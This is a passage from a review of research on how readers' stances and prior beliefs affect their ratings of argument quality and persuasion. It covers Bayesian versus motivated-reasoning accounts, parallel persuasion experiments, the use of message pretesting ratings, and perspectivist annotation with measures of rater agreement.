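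The design works only if the first guesses were true medians. Participants also gave a range for each answer, and the results were similar for guesses exactly in the middle of that range. Another explanation, which Thaler could not fully rule out, is that people guessed hastily at first, then thought again when they saw the message and moved closer to what they really believed, which would often be closer to their party's position. If so, welcome messages might have prompted more thought, but participants spent about as long on them (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds).

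Wishes therefore have a modest effect on whom people trust. In the website example, prior beliefs alone produced a gap of 47 points between the two readers. The comparison is loose, because the numbers are invented and the readers' beliefs are far apart, but it shows that a large gap between camps doesn't require strong wishes. Thaler's messages also gave no reasons, and Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, pointed out that people hardly ever receive information of this kind outside an experiment.

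### Rating a study before seeing its result

In the experiments in *Of preferences and priors*, which used more realistic material, some people judged a study before they knew its findings. Celniker's dissertation describes this approach in detail. In one experiment, participants read about research that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. They answered specific questions about the method, such as whether ten pairs was an appropriate sample size. Some answered before learning that the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate in eight of the ten pairs, and others answered afterwards.

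Among people who did not know the result, support for capital punishment had almost no relation to their ratings. Among people who knew it, each extra point of support raised the rating by 0.26 points. Both were measured on seven-point scales, so the ratings of the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents differed by about 1.6 points. If supporters and opponents had different ideas about what makes a good study, their ratings should also have differed when they did not know the result.

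Baron and Jost defended rating information partly by what one already believes, so they would not necessarily call the second finding a bias. The website example supports them, since the sceptic was right to consider the website less reliable after a surprising statement.

Celniker replied that a study of ten pairs of states has the same sample whatever it finds. People who mark down every study that contradicts them would also discount the evidence that could correct them. The reply is convincing for features readers can see, such as sample size, but weaker for hidden flaws, because a surprising result does make an error in the data more likely. The ratings combined both kinds of judgment, since participants also said how valid they would find the results.

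Even where knowing a study's result distorted a rating, the cause was not necessarily a wish for a particular result. Celniker traced separate biases to people's feelings and to their expectations, and only the bias from feelings is evidence of motivated reasoning. Expectations could bias even someone with no stake in the death penalty. The distortion came mostly from people marking down studies that went against their views, and less from marking up studies that supported them.

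### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

Little and Nunnari used another property of Bayes' rule: the order in which people receive information should not affect their final beliefs, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in any order gives the same result. But something that makes people want to reach a particular conclusion should have more influence when it comes first, because it can then affect how they interpret everything that follows.

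In their first experiment, Americans read about real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They saw endorsements from their own party or the other one, either before or after reading reasons for or against the proposal. They showed the usual pattern of rating reasons as more persuasive when these fitted their earlier opinion or their party's position. But the endorsements had no more effect on final opinions when people saw them before the reasons than after them, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order.

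The second experiment left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. People assigned to argue for it were more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. The difference was about 7% when they learned their side only after reading the information, and almost 12% when they knew it from the start. Having to argue for a position apparently changed how they read the information.

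Raters of arguments are usually in the position of the people in the first experiment, who only had to evaluate what they read. This similarity favours the Bayesian account, because the familiar gap in persuasiveness appeared in that experiment without any sign of a motive. But the proposals did not divide the parties, and the only motive tested was one that an endorsement could trigger. Someone who has opposed vaccination for years has a side before reading anything, and changing the order of the information would not change that. Thaler's questions about crime, climate change and guns were closer to that situation, which may be why he found an effect and Little and Nunnari did not.

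### Do friendly arguments bring more to mind?

If raters' beliefs affect their scores without any wish being involved, the effect may come through memory. An argument for vaccination might remind a supporter of other good reasons to vaccinate, and the supporter might then give the argument credit for reasons it doesn't contain.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this idea in their 2025 study at University College London, in which beliefs affected quality ratings. After rating eight arguments, participants took a surprise memory test. For each argument, they saw ten statements and rated their confidence that each had been part of it, from 1 (definitely new) to 6 (definitely old). If friendly arguments call up related knowledge, people should be better at recognising friendly statements they had read, but should also falsely recognise more friendly statements they had not read.

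Participants could tell old statements from new ones, with confidence ratings 1.45 points higher for the old ones. But they showed no general tendency to recognise more of the statements they agreed with. A small effect appeared only for arguments that contained evidence on both sides, where old and new statements were harder to distinguish. For these arguments, confidence differed by 0.24 points between the statements people disagreed with most and those they agreed with most. An effect this small and limited can hardly explain why beliefs influenced the ratings of both kinds of argument.

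The test does not rule out every role for memory. It measured whether people confused their own knowledge with the text, so it would have missed a supporter who thought of extra reasons but knew they were not in the text. It also did not cover objections, which are what people search for in Edwards and Smith's account.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues suggested that two processes may be at work. One is the reasonable use of prior beliefs that Bayesian models describe. The other is attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Deciding whether a conclusion sounds true is much easier than working out how well 75 words of mixed evidence support it. Raters who substitute the easier question are not reasoning well, but they are not defending their side either.

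### When prior beliefs do not belong in a rating

Whether raters should use their prior beliefs depends partly on what the researcher asked. Participants in the University College London study rated how well the evidence supported the conclusion. In Bayesian terms, they were judging the likelihood ratio, which two people can agree on even if they start with very different beliefs. A rater can fairly give a low score because a premise seems false, but one who accepts the premises and gives a low score only because the conclusion seems unlikely has answered a different question. This is an error even if the rater has no wish for the conclusion to be false.

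Raters can also count the same belief twice. After the sceptic in the website example reads that the vaccine is safe, their belief that it is safe should rise from 0.1 to 0.25, and their trust in the website should fall to 0.17. If the sceptic lowers their trust first and then uses the lower figure to weigh the same statement, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.4 and their belief rises only to 0.13. This counts the starting belief twice, because the sceptic lowered their trust on the grounds that the claim already seemed improbable. The sceptic should apply the reduced trust to the website's next statement on another topic, but not to the statement that caused the reduction.

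Supporters can make the same mistake in the other direction. A supporter who counts the prior twice ends up at 0.98 instead of 0.96, which makes little practical difference because the supporter was already almost certain. Double counting therefore matters most when people read arguments against their own view.

Something similar can happen when one person uses another's ratings as evidence. If a sceptic's score of 4 reflects how believable the conclusion seemed, a researcher who reads it as a measure of how well the argument supports its conclusion will treat the sceptic's doubts about vaccines as a flaw in the argument. Anyone who shares those doubts and uses the score to decide how far to trust the argument will then count them again.

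Low ratings alone are not enough to tell whether a sceptic has reasoned soundly. On the Bayesian account, readers who give an opposing argument a poor score because of their prior beliefs should still move some way towards its conclusion, as long as they think the evidence is at all more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false. In the website example, the sceptic has good reason to distrust the source and still moves from 0.10 to 0.25.

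## The view that stance moves ratings but arguments persuade both sides alike

In the website example, the hypothetical sceptic distrusted the source but still moved towards its conclusion. To find out whether real readers do this, researchers have to measure both how people rate an argument and how it changes their opinions. Guess and Coppock, two political scientists, measured both in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which reports three survey experiments. People on opposite sides rated the same evidence very differently, but when the evidence changed their opinions, it generally moved both sides in the same direction.

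Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, turned this into a general thesis that information moves everyone in the same direction and by about the same amount. On a graph, the average opinions of two camps would form parallel lines that are far apart. By the 2021 draft, the thesis was explicitly about group averages. A weaker version is only that arguments do not backfire by pushing a group away from the argument's conclusion.

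Coppock uses an imaginary Thanksgiving dinner to show how someone can hate an argument and still be moved by it. A progressive listens to an uncle argue for a wall on the Mexican border. On a 100-point scale, the progressive's liking for the uncle falls from 90 to 8, yet support for spending on other border security rises from 20 to 25. Support for the wall itself drops from 2 to 1. Coppock attributes that drop to a group cue, since the listener now links the wall with people they dislike. The thesis doesn't cover group cues because it is about reasons and evidence.

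### Reported change and measured change

The Stanford students who read about capital punishment said the evidence had moved the two camps further apart. Guess and Coppock doubt that it did, because of how the students' answers were obtained. The effect of an argument on a reader is the difference between two opinions:

effect = opinion after reading − opinion the same person would have had without reading

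People who report how far an argument moved them cannot observe what they would have thought without it, so they have to guess, and they may guess badly. Some may also use the question to restate their position. For example, a supporter of capital punishment who has just dismissed a study against it might answer "more in favour" to mean "still in favour".

With random assignment, a researcher doesn't have to guess what readers would have thought without the argument. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 200 vaccine sceptics to decide who reads the measles argument. Afterwards, the readers average 3.4 on an 11-point scale of agreement and the others average 3.0. Apart from chance differences, the two groups started out alike, and any drift in opinion affects both, so the argument moved sceptics by about 0.4 points on average. The researcher can then repeat the test with 200 supporters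 to see whether the argument moves them the same way.

Many pollsters ask the same people for their views before and after they read an argument. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, compared this method with asking each person once and comparing randomly assigned groups. In one experiment, 2,002 Americans answered questions about letting the government negotiate lower drug prices. Among people asked once, reading that negotiation could limit access to new drugs lowered support by 23 percentage points, from 95% to 72%. Among people asked before and after, support fell by 51 points, to 42%. In another experiment, with 1,969 people, an argument about corrupt local officials lowered support for Washington, D.C., statehood by 2.2 points when groups were compared and by 9.2 points when the same people answered twice,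 although the difference between the methods was less certain (p = 0.07).

McDonald and Hanmer think that repeating a question invites people to revise their answer. People may also assume that a survey would not ask the same thing twice, and so say how they feel about the argument instead of about the policy. In that case, a before-and-after measure is partly a rating of the argument and will agree with ratings for that reason alone. Guess and Coppock also recorded opinions beforehand, but in a separate survey, and estimated effects by comparing randomly assigned groups.

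### Gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty

The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some participants read nothing. Others saw graphs from an invented study showing that states with stricter gun laws had either fewer or more gun deaths and assaults.

In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched two videos. The videos both argued for a higher minimum wage, both argued against it, or took opposite sides. A small control group watched videos about routine legal requirements instead.

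The third experiment adapted the Stanford materials. Guess and Coppock recruited 686 people, again through Mechanical Turk, nearly all of whom had clear and consistent views on capital punishment. Each person read two invented research reports, each of which concluded that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that there was no clear pattern.

The table gives the average effects in each camp, adjusted for participants' characteristics. "For" means evidence or arguments in favour of stricter gun laws, a higher minimum wage or the death penalty. The gun control figures compare readers with people who read nothing. The minimum wage figures compare watching two videos on the same side with watching one on each side, and the death penalty figures give the effect of each additional report.

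| Outcome | For: opponents | For: supporters | Against: opponents | Against: supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws (percentage points) | +2 | +1 | −3 | −7 |
| Preferred minimum wage (dollars an hour) | +0.60 | +1.40 | −0.70 | −1.70 |
| Support for raising it (7-point scale) | +0.77 | +0.35 | −0.13 | −0.48 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (7-point scale) | +0.31 | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
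| Support for the death penalty (7-point scale) | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

Every figure is in the direction of the evidence. When Guess and Coppock's index of four gun policy questions is included, 23 of 24 estimates are in that direction, and the exception is tiny. But only 11 of the 24 were statistically significant, and the evidence barely moved the index. The only clear effect in the gun control experiment, the 7-point fall among supporters of stricter laws, came from an analysis that Guess and Coppock had not planned in advance. The gun control results are therefore stronger evidence against backlash than for persuasion.

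The claim that both camps move by similar amounts has weaker support than the claim about direction. After two videos in favour of a higher minimum wage, supporters raised their preferred wage by more than twice as much as opponents did. But opponents moved twice as far as supporters on the 7-point question about raising the minimum wage, where many supporters were already close to the top of the scale.

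Capital punishment is a harder case for the thesis. Going from two reports against deterrence to two reports for it raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. But it raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters and only 0.23 among opponents, a difference too large to put down to chance. Opponents had plenty of room to move up the scale. Perhaps they objected to executions on moral grounds, so evidence of deterrence gave them little reason to change their minds.

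Coppock concedes that a large enough experiment will find some difference between any two groups, but argues that such differences rarely matter in politics. In one of his examples, a study with Emily Ekins and David Kirby, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Democrats and Republicans both moved half a point to a full point towards his position on a 7-point scale. This held in both an online sample of about 1,000 people and a sample of policy professionals, among whom the parties started about 2.5 points apart.

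### The Stanford experiment, repeated

Of the participants in the capital punishment experiment, 118 (50 supporters and 68 opponents) read one report on each side, exactly as the Stanford students had. Guess and Coppock analysed their answers the same way the original researchers had.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 4.00 | −1.54 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −0.10 | 0.68 |
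| Reported change in support for the death penalty, over both studies | +2.58 | −3.06 |

The stance effect in the ratings replicated closely. Supporters rated the study on their own side 4.1 points more convincing than the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.2 points more convincing, compared with gaps of 3.2 and 2.2 at Stanford. Participants also reported moving further apart than the Stanford students had. The one sign of open-mindedness in the students' reports only partly replicated. After reading only the findings, the students had said that unwelcome results moved them slightly toward the other side. The new participants said the same about their belief in deterrence, but said their support for the death penalty had moved slightly the other way.

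The conclusion that mixed evidence polarises people did not hold up. Everyone in the Stanford study read the same mix, so there was no group with different evidence to compare them with. Guess and Coppock compared five groups given different evidence, and both sides' views shifted in the direction of the evidence they read.

The two tables show that supporters found the study on their own side far more convincing, yet each additional report of that kind raised their belief in deterrence by only 0.12 points, while each report against deterrence lowered it by 0.36. Opponents also moved further in response to the findings they rated lower (0.31 points compared with 0.20). So a low rating from the other camp does not show that a text has failed to persuade that camp. The differences between these effects are small and uncertain. They are also to be expected, because people who already accept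 a conclusion have less to learn from another argument for it, and this applies to almost any argument for a reader's own side.

### Small effects, mild texts and hidden individuals

Persuasion in these experiments was usually slight. Coppock estimates that an article or a video typically shifts opinion by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and that between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days. Effects were also weaker in both Mechanical Turk experiments when the researchers asked again at least ten days later. Changes this small leave the camps about as far apart as before, and if both camps really do move in parallel, the distance between them does not shrink at all.

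Small effects may also explain why experts disagree about whether persuasion works. Druckman, a political scientist, contrasts a study that found campaigns clearly persuasive with another assessment, that sizeable effects from campaigning "seem very unlikely to be observed". They could both be right if campaigns do persuade people, but only slightly.

The texts were also milder than most political arguments. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that people who calmly read summaries of academic studies might hold more stubbornly to their views if they had to argue with an opponent. They speculate that where the two sides routinely insult each other, new evidence could push their views further apart. Outside an experiment, people can also avoid arguments they expect to dislike. These are good reasons to doubt that a leaflet would calm a public dispute about vaccines, but they matter less for a rating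 task, in which people sit alone and read what the researcher gives them.

More awkwardly, an average can hide people who did not move, or who moved in the opposite direction. The measles argument would move 100 sceptics up by 0.4 points on average if 40 of them moved up one point and the rest stayed put, or if 60 moved up one point, 20 stayed put and 20 moved down one point. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their design can detect backlash in a group but can't rule it out in individuals.

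The researchers looked for backlash partly by checking whether opinions spread out, as they usually should if an argument moves some people up and others down. The capital punishment experiment showed no convincing sign of this. In the minimum wage experiment, though, preferred wages had a standard deviation of $2.77 in the control group and $4.28 among people who watched one pair of opposing videos. That could be backlash, or some people could have moved further than others.

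The other check was a statistical model that predicted each participant's response from characteristics such as party and earlier opinion. It predicted that 93% of people would move towards evidence in favour of a policy and 77% towards evidence against it. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* notes that the 93% came from a single run of a partly random procedure and new runs gave between 97.7% and 99.6%. Even so, the model only estimates the average response among people with a given profile, so it would miss a stubborn sceptic whose profile matched that of a persuadable one.

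### Do ratings predict which argument persuades?

Even if readers undervalue arguments they oppose, ratings could still be useful for ranking arguments. A campaign choosing between the measles argument and the mother's testimony could ask parents which they find more convincing and print that one. Health campaigns often test messages this way.

Evidence supported the practice. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and measures of its actual effect, which is respectable for this kind of research. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected that this is a correlation across people, while a campaign needs to compare messages. An invented example shows how much correlations across people and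 across messages can differ. Three people read each argument, rate it from 1 to 7 and then shift their opinion by some number of points.

| | Ratings | Shifts of the same readers | Average rating | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles argument | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Mother's testimony | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 |

Across the six readers, people who rate an argument higher tend to shift further, with a correlation of 0.45 between ratings and shifts. But a campaign that relied on ratings would print the less persuasive argument, because it has the higher average rating.

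In a 2018 review, O'Keefe examined how often the message that people rate as more persuasive is also the more effective one. This was true in 58% of 151 comparisons between two messages, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rank by rating and their rank by effect was −0.05. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a message will change more minds than another.

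O'Keefe also suggested why people's ratings might still predict their own later behaviour. A smoker who already plans to quit finds an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and then quits, but would have quit without it. The rating reflects the smoker's intentions more than the advertisement's persuasiveness. The stance effect on contested issues is similar, because people's existing views influence how they rate arguments.

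Defenders of ratings can point to *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), which analysed two sets of data, from 202 and 204 people who had seen messages designed to frighten them into healthier behaviour. The results were more consistent with perceived effectiveness leading to persuasion than with the reverse. But the researchers measured both at a single time, which makes it hard to tell which came first. Even if a good impression helps to persuade, a message can also work in ways that readers don't notice or don't give it credit for.

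The 58% may make ratings look worse than they are, because the measures of effectiveness contain errors too. If ratings and experiments each identify the better of two messages 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. The 70% figures are invented, but an experiment can easily misjudge which of two messages is better when their effects are similar, as they often are. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments by American political campaigns, which had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. They found small but meaningful differences in how well the advertisements persuaded, and common theories of persuasion had only a limited ability to predict these differences. Errors in measuring effectiveness could hide a modest link between ratings and effects, but could hardly hide a strong one.

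Ratings did better in a small study of contested issues. In *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2018), 141 students read three arguments for and three against either animal testing or the death penalty. They rated the strength of each argument and gave their opinions on the issue before and after reading. They also gave their opinions twice on the other issue, which they read nothing about, so that the researchers could subtract the ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale.

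Bardolph and Coulson split each student's rating of an argument into two parts, strength and bias. Strength was the argument's average rating in earlier experiments, where the participants' opinions (39 people for animal testing and 48 for the death penalty) were spread about evenly between the two sides. Bias was the difference between the student's rating and that average. Both parts predicted how opinions changed, with a coefficient of 0.27 for strength and 0.20 for bias. Students moved towards the side whose arguments the earlier participants had rated as stronger, and also towards the side they themselves had overrated.

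The result for strength gives some support to averaging ratings over both camps, although Bardolph and Coulson overstate the case by calling these averages "objective", since an average includes whatever both sides like. The result for bias casts some doubt on the view that stance affects only ratings, because it suggests that students who favoured their own side's arguments also moved somewhat further towards that side than others did. However, the bias may not have caused the movement. The students rated the arguments before giving their final opinions, and a student who had just been persuaded by an argument would naturally have rated it highly. The study also asked the same people twice, which can let their feelings about an argument affect their answers about the issue.

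To find out whether the measles argument or the mother's testimony would win over more sceptics, a researcher should therefore randomly assign sceptics to read one, the other or neither, and then measure their opinions. The researcher need not wait to see who vaccinates, because *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies and found that messages differ in much the same way whether their effects are measured on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Such an experiment needs far more people than a rating task, which is one reason researchers keep using ratings, including to train language models. It also measures persuasion rather than quality, so the more persuasive argument need not be the better one.

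## The view that argument quality differs from reader to reader

Suppose the vaccine supporter and the sceptic both read the measles argument carefully and still score it 6 and 4. A researcher who wants a single score will usually record the average, 5, and treat the difference as error. Perspectivists, most of whom study software that processes human language, object that a question like this can have several valid answers. They see disagreement among raters as information about readers, and think that averaging the scores discards part of what quality is.

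Romberg and colleagues consider argument quality unavoidably subjective. If a supporter and a sceptic give an argument different scores that average 5, the average matches neither score and is the same as if both had answered 5. A majority vote can discard even more information about their disagreement, because four supporters who agree will always outvote one sceptic.

Careful readers can disagree partly because arguments leave much unsaid. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument that a multi-party political system would bring "many new and fresh ideas". Two annotators supplied different reasons why new ideas are good. One thought the argument appealed to equal concern for everyone, and the other thought it appealed to achievement and personal security.

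The measles argument also has this kind of gap. Its premises include the fact that babies depend on the immunity of the children around them, but not the claim that parents owe anything to other people's babies. A supporter may believe in such a duty, while a sceptic may think parents are responsible only for their own child. The two could then accept every stated fact and still disagree about how well the facts support the conclusion, and it would be hard to call the sceptic's rating of 4 a mistake.

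*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) describes a weak version of perspectivism, in which researchers keep each person's ratings, and a strong version, in which they also use the disagreement to train and evaluate models. Researchers can adopt the weak version without believing that quality is relative, because someone who thinks some raters are wrong also needs the individual ratings to identify them.

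The strong version of this view needs a way to tell a difference in perspective from a mistake. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better study design would remove, such as confusion over an incomplete text, from disagreement that follows raters' party, race or gender, which it classes as genuine difference in evaluation. But mistakes can also vary with raters' politics. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025) reports an experiment in the Netherlands, repeated in the United States, in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge could affect their judgment of political stances. A text's position is closer to a matter of fact than its quality is, so some of those annotators were probably wrong.

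### Ratings without raters

Few datasets let researchers test whether raters' own views affect how they rate arguments. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets on argument quality and found that only 24 included individual ratings. They considered 14 of these 24 datasets relevant to perspectivist research. For 45 datasets, the creators gave no information about the raters. Only five recorded the raters' stance, which is needed to calculate its effect on ratings.

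Some researchers remove disagreement from their data before they publish. Three datasets exclude raters whose answers did not match those of the others. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, collected ratings from 108 students and had more than three sets of ratings for 163 of the arguments. For each of these, they kept the three sets that agreed most, which makes the students seem to agree more than they did. Romberg and colleagues, who obtained the full set of ratings, criticise excluding inconsistent raters because it treats diversity as error.

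### How researchers measure agreement

Perspectivists often support their case with low values of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how far raters agree:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is how much ratings of the same argument differ on average. Expected disagreement is how much any two ratings in the dataset differ on average, whichever arguments they belong to. For scores on a scale, researchers often square the differences so that large ones count for more. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. An alpha of 0 means that ratings of the same argument differ as much as ratings picked at random, and a negative alpha means they differ more.

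The supporter scores the measles argument 6 and the mother's testimony 5, while the sceptic scores them 4 and 3. Both give a score of 1 to a third text, which only repeats that vaccines are good.

| Texts included | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles argument and testimony | 4.0 | 3.3 | −0.20 |
| The same two and the repetitive text | 2.7 | 8.5 | 0.69 |

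With two texts, alpha is negative even though both raters prefer the measles argument. Alpha counts it as disagreement when one rater scores higher overall than the other, so a low value does not show that readers rank arguments differently. Adding one terrible text raises alpha to 0.69, although both raters' scores for the other two stay the same. Researchers who remove bad arguments before collecting ratings should therefore expect a lower alpha.

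### Readers of different political orientation

*Challenge or Empower* (El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to build readers' politics into the measurement of quality. The team recruited 12 liberals and 12 conservatives. Three from each group read each of 1,000 *New York Times* editorials, with the title and source hidden, and reported whether it had challenged their stance, reinforced it or done neither. Agreement (alpha) was 0.32 among liberals and 0.29 among conservatives, but only 0.16 among all the readers together.

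Some of this difference was built into the question. A liberal and a conservative who are equally impressed by an editorial for gun control should answer "reinforced" and "challenged" respectively. But El Baff and colleagues also calculated agreement on whether an editorial had any effect, and alpha again fell, from 0.30 and 0.32 within the camps to 0.17 overall. Conservatives answered "no effect" much more often (1,282 times out of 3,000, compared with 708 for liberals), but that difference alone would have lowered alpha only to about 0.29, so liberals and conservatives must also have reacted to different editorials.

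This is better evidence for the perspectivist view than a low alpha alone, but conservatives may have felt reinforced only on the issues where they agreed with the newspaper. El Baff and colleagues recorded readers' general political ideology as a substitute for their stance on each issue, so their data cannot distinguish this explanation from a difference in what the two camps consider a good argument.

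In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) compared how well readers' beliefs and the language of the arguments predict votes in online debates. They collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, where users vote on which debater did better and state their own position before and after. They trained simple statistical models to predict individual votes, basing some on how closely the voter's ideology or opinions matched each debater's and others on features of the language, such as length, politeness and rhetorical questions. The table shows how often the best models of each kind were right, next to a baseline that always picks the side that wins more often.

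| Prediction | Baseline | Reader's beliefs | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets more points from the voter, political debates | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| Who gets more points from the voter, all debates | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% |
| Who changes the voter's mind, religious debates | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Who changes the voter's mind, all debates | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Durmus and Cardie concluded that prior beliefs matter more than language. Their figures support this for the points debaters received but hardly for changes of mind, which models based on beliefs and models based on language predicted about equally well. This contrast fits the view that stance affects ratings more than persuasion, but it is only suggestive, because the analysis of points used opponents with different political ideologies and the analysis of changed minds used opponents with different religious ones.

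The comparison also put the language features at a disadvantage. A model given only the text must predict the same winner for every voter in a debate, so its accuracy on the political debates could not exceed 75.4%. Counting exclamation marks and polite phrases is a crude way to measure how well someone argued. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so some may have voted for a like-minded debater and paid little attention to what that person wrote.

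Readers can also differ in ways unrelated to their side of an issue. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) gave people a personality test and asked for their views on issues such as abortion before and after they read an argument. Conscientious people were more convinced by emotional exchanges from online forums. A panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents could still be unbalanced in a trait such as conscientiousness.

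### Eight hundred arguments at an imaginary town hall

The most detailed recent evidence comes from ContArgA, a collection of 800 arguments on 39 topics, including mandatory retirement and plastic bottles. In *Trust Me, I Can Convince You*, Greschner, Weber and Klinger (2025) asked people in the United Kingdom and Ireland for their stance on a topic, then told them to imagine a town-hall meeting where a speaker, described only as an old or young man or woman, made an argument about it. Participants reported their emotions, rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5, and gave their stance again. Five people rated each argument, giving 4,000 sets of answers.

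One speaker argued that retirement should be mandatory because people cannot compete with their colleagues after a certain age. The five raters gave this argument 4, 1, 3, 2 and 1. Across the whole collection, alpha for convincingness was 0.06, so two ratings of the same argument were on average barely closer than two ratings picked at random. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) notes that agreement was also low in the large dataset by Gretz and colleagues, averaging 0.12 on kappa, a similar measure, and that they attributed this to the subjectivity of the task.

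Greschner and colleagues designed the study to bring out differences between readers, and they think the alpha of 0.06 justifies a perspectivist analysis rather than indicating poor data. They have a point about the data, since they used seven attention checks and excluded people who failed them. But the figure can't show that quality differs between readers, because alpha also falls when some people give higher scores overall than others. They also selected the arguments by hand, checking for instance that each one tried to persuade, which probably removed some of the worst. How pleasant participants found an argument correlated at 0.58 with how convincing they found it, which is also what we would expect if raters defend their own side.

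Even when individual readers agree very little, averaging enough of their ratings can recover the part they share. If alpha is calculated from squared differences, it is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the arguments themselves. With an alpha of 0.06, the average scores from two groups of five raters would correlate at about 0.24. With groups of 100, the correlation would be about 0.86.

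In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 3,234 people compare excerpts from political debates between 22 debaters, 13 human and nine based on language models. In each comparison, both speakers argued for the same side. Agreement between judges was low (alpha = 0.19), yet the overall ranking of the debaters was highly stable, and all nine language-model debaters ranked above every human. Each pair of debaters received 42 judgments, which helps explain the stability.

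However, a stable shared preference isn't necessarily a preference for better reasoning. When Robinson and colleagues instead decided the winners by formal debate rules, the language models did substantially worse and humans were competitive.

Researchers need evidence that disagreement among annotators is consistent to show that it reflects their perspectives. *ARGUS* (2026) describes one check, for the simpler task of deciding whether an online comment tells a story. Seven annotators agreed only moderately, but they formed two distinct groups by who agreed with whom, a pattern that random errors would be unlikely to produce. This check works only if the same people rate many of the same texts, and in ContArgA nobody rated more than two arguments on a topic.

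Another check is whether a model can learn to predict each person's ratings. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as politeness and toxicity. The predictions were worse for people who often disagreed with other raters. Those people may have had unusual views that the algorithms failed to learn, or they may have answered carelessly, leaving little to learn. If the views were real, models built to preserve minority opinions are worst at representing them.

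### The author a reader imagines

Stance could affect a rating through how readers imagine an argument's author, which ContArgA also recorded. Participants described the author's education and personality after reading little more than a sentence or two. In *Says Who?*, Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026) analysed these descriptions and found that participants readily imagined an author but rarely agreed on what the author was like. For one argument, one participant described the author as "well-educated" and another as "naive".

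Participants imagined authors who resembled themselves, particularly when they and the author were on the same side. The table gives the correlation between participants' own traits and those they attributed to the author.

| Trait | Participant agreed with the argument's stance | Participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.05 |
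| Emotional stability | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | −0.13 |

Participants also found an argument more convincing when they imagined its author as agreeable (a correlation of 0.39), conscientious (0.22) or well educated (0.20).

These findings suggest how a reader's stance could affect their rating. A vaccine sceptic reads an argument that parents should vaccinate and pictures its author as an official who has never worried about a child's reaction to an injection, while a supporter pictures a sensible parent much like themselves. Neither can check the argument's claim about when babies complete their injections, so each relies on their picture of the author, and the sceptic trusts the claim less. The sceptic then gives the argument a lower score without finding any fault in its reasoning, and may not realise that they were guessing what the author was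 like.

The correlations do not show that this happens. Participants rated the argument before they described the speaker, so a convincing argument may have made the speaker seem agreeable. Weber and colleagues suggest a halo effect of this kind, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities look better. Generous participants may also have thought well of both the argument and the speaker. The resemblance between readers and imagined authors on their own side could be partly accurate, since people who share a stance often share other characteristics. The correlations are also small. The largest in the table, 0.28, accounts for about 8% of the variation.

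Participants rated the speaker's identity as less important to the emotion they felt (1.89 out of 5) than the argument (3.56) or their own identity (3.05). But the question was only about emotion, and people are not always aware of what has influenced them.

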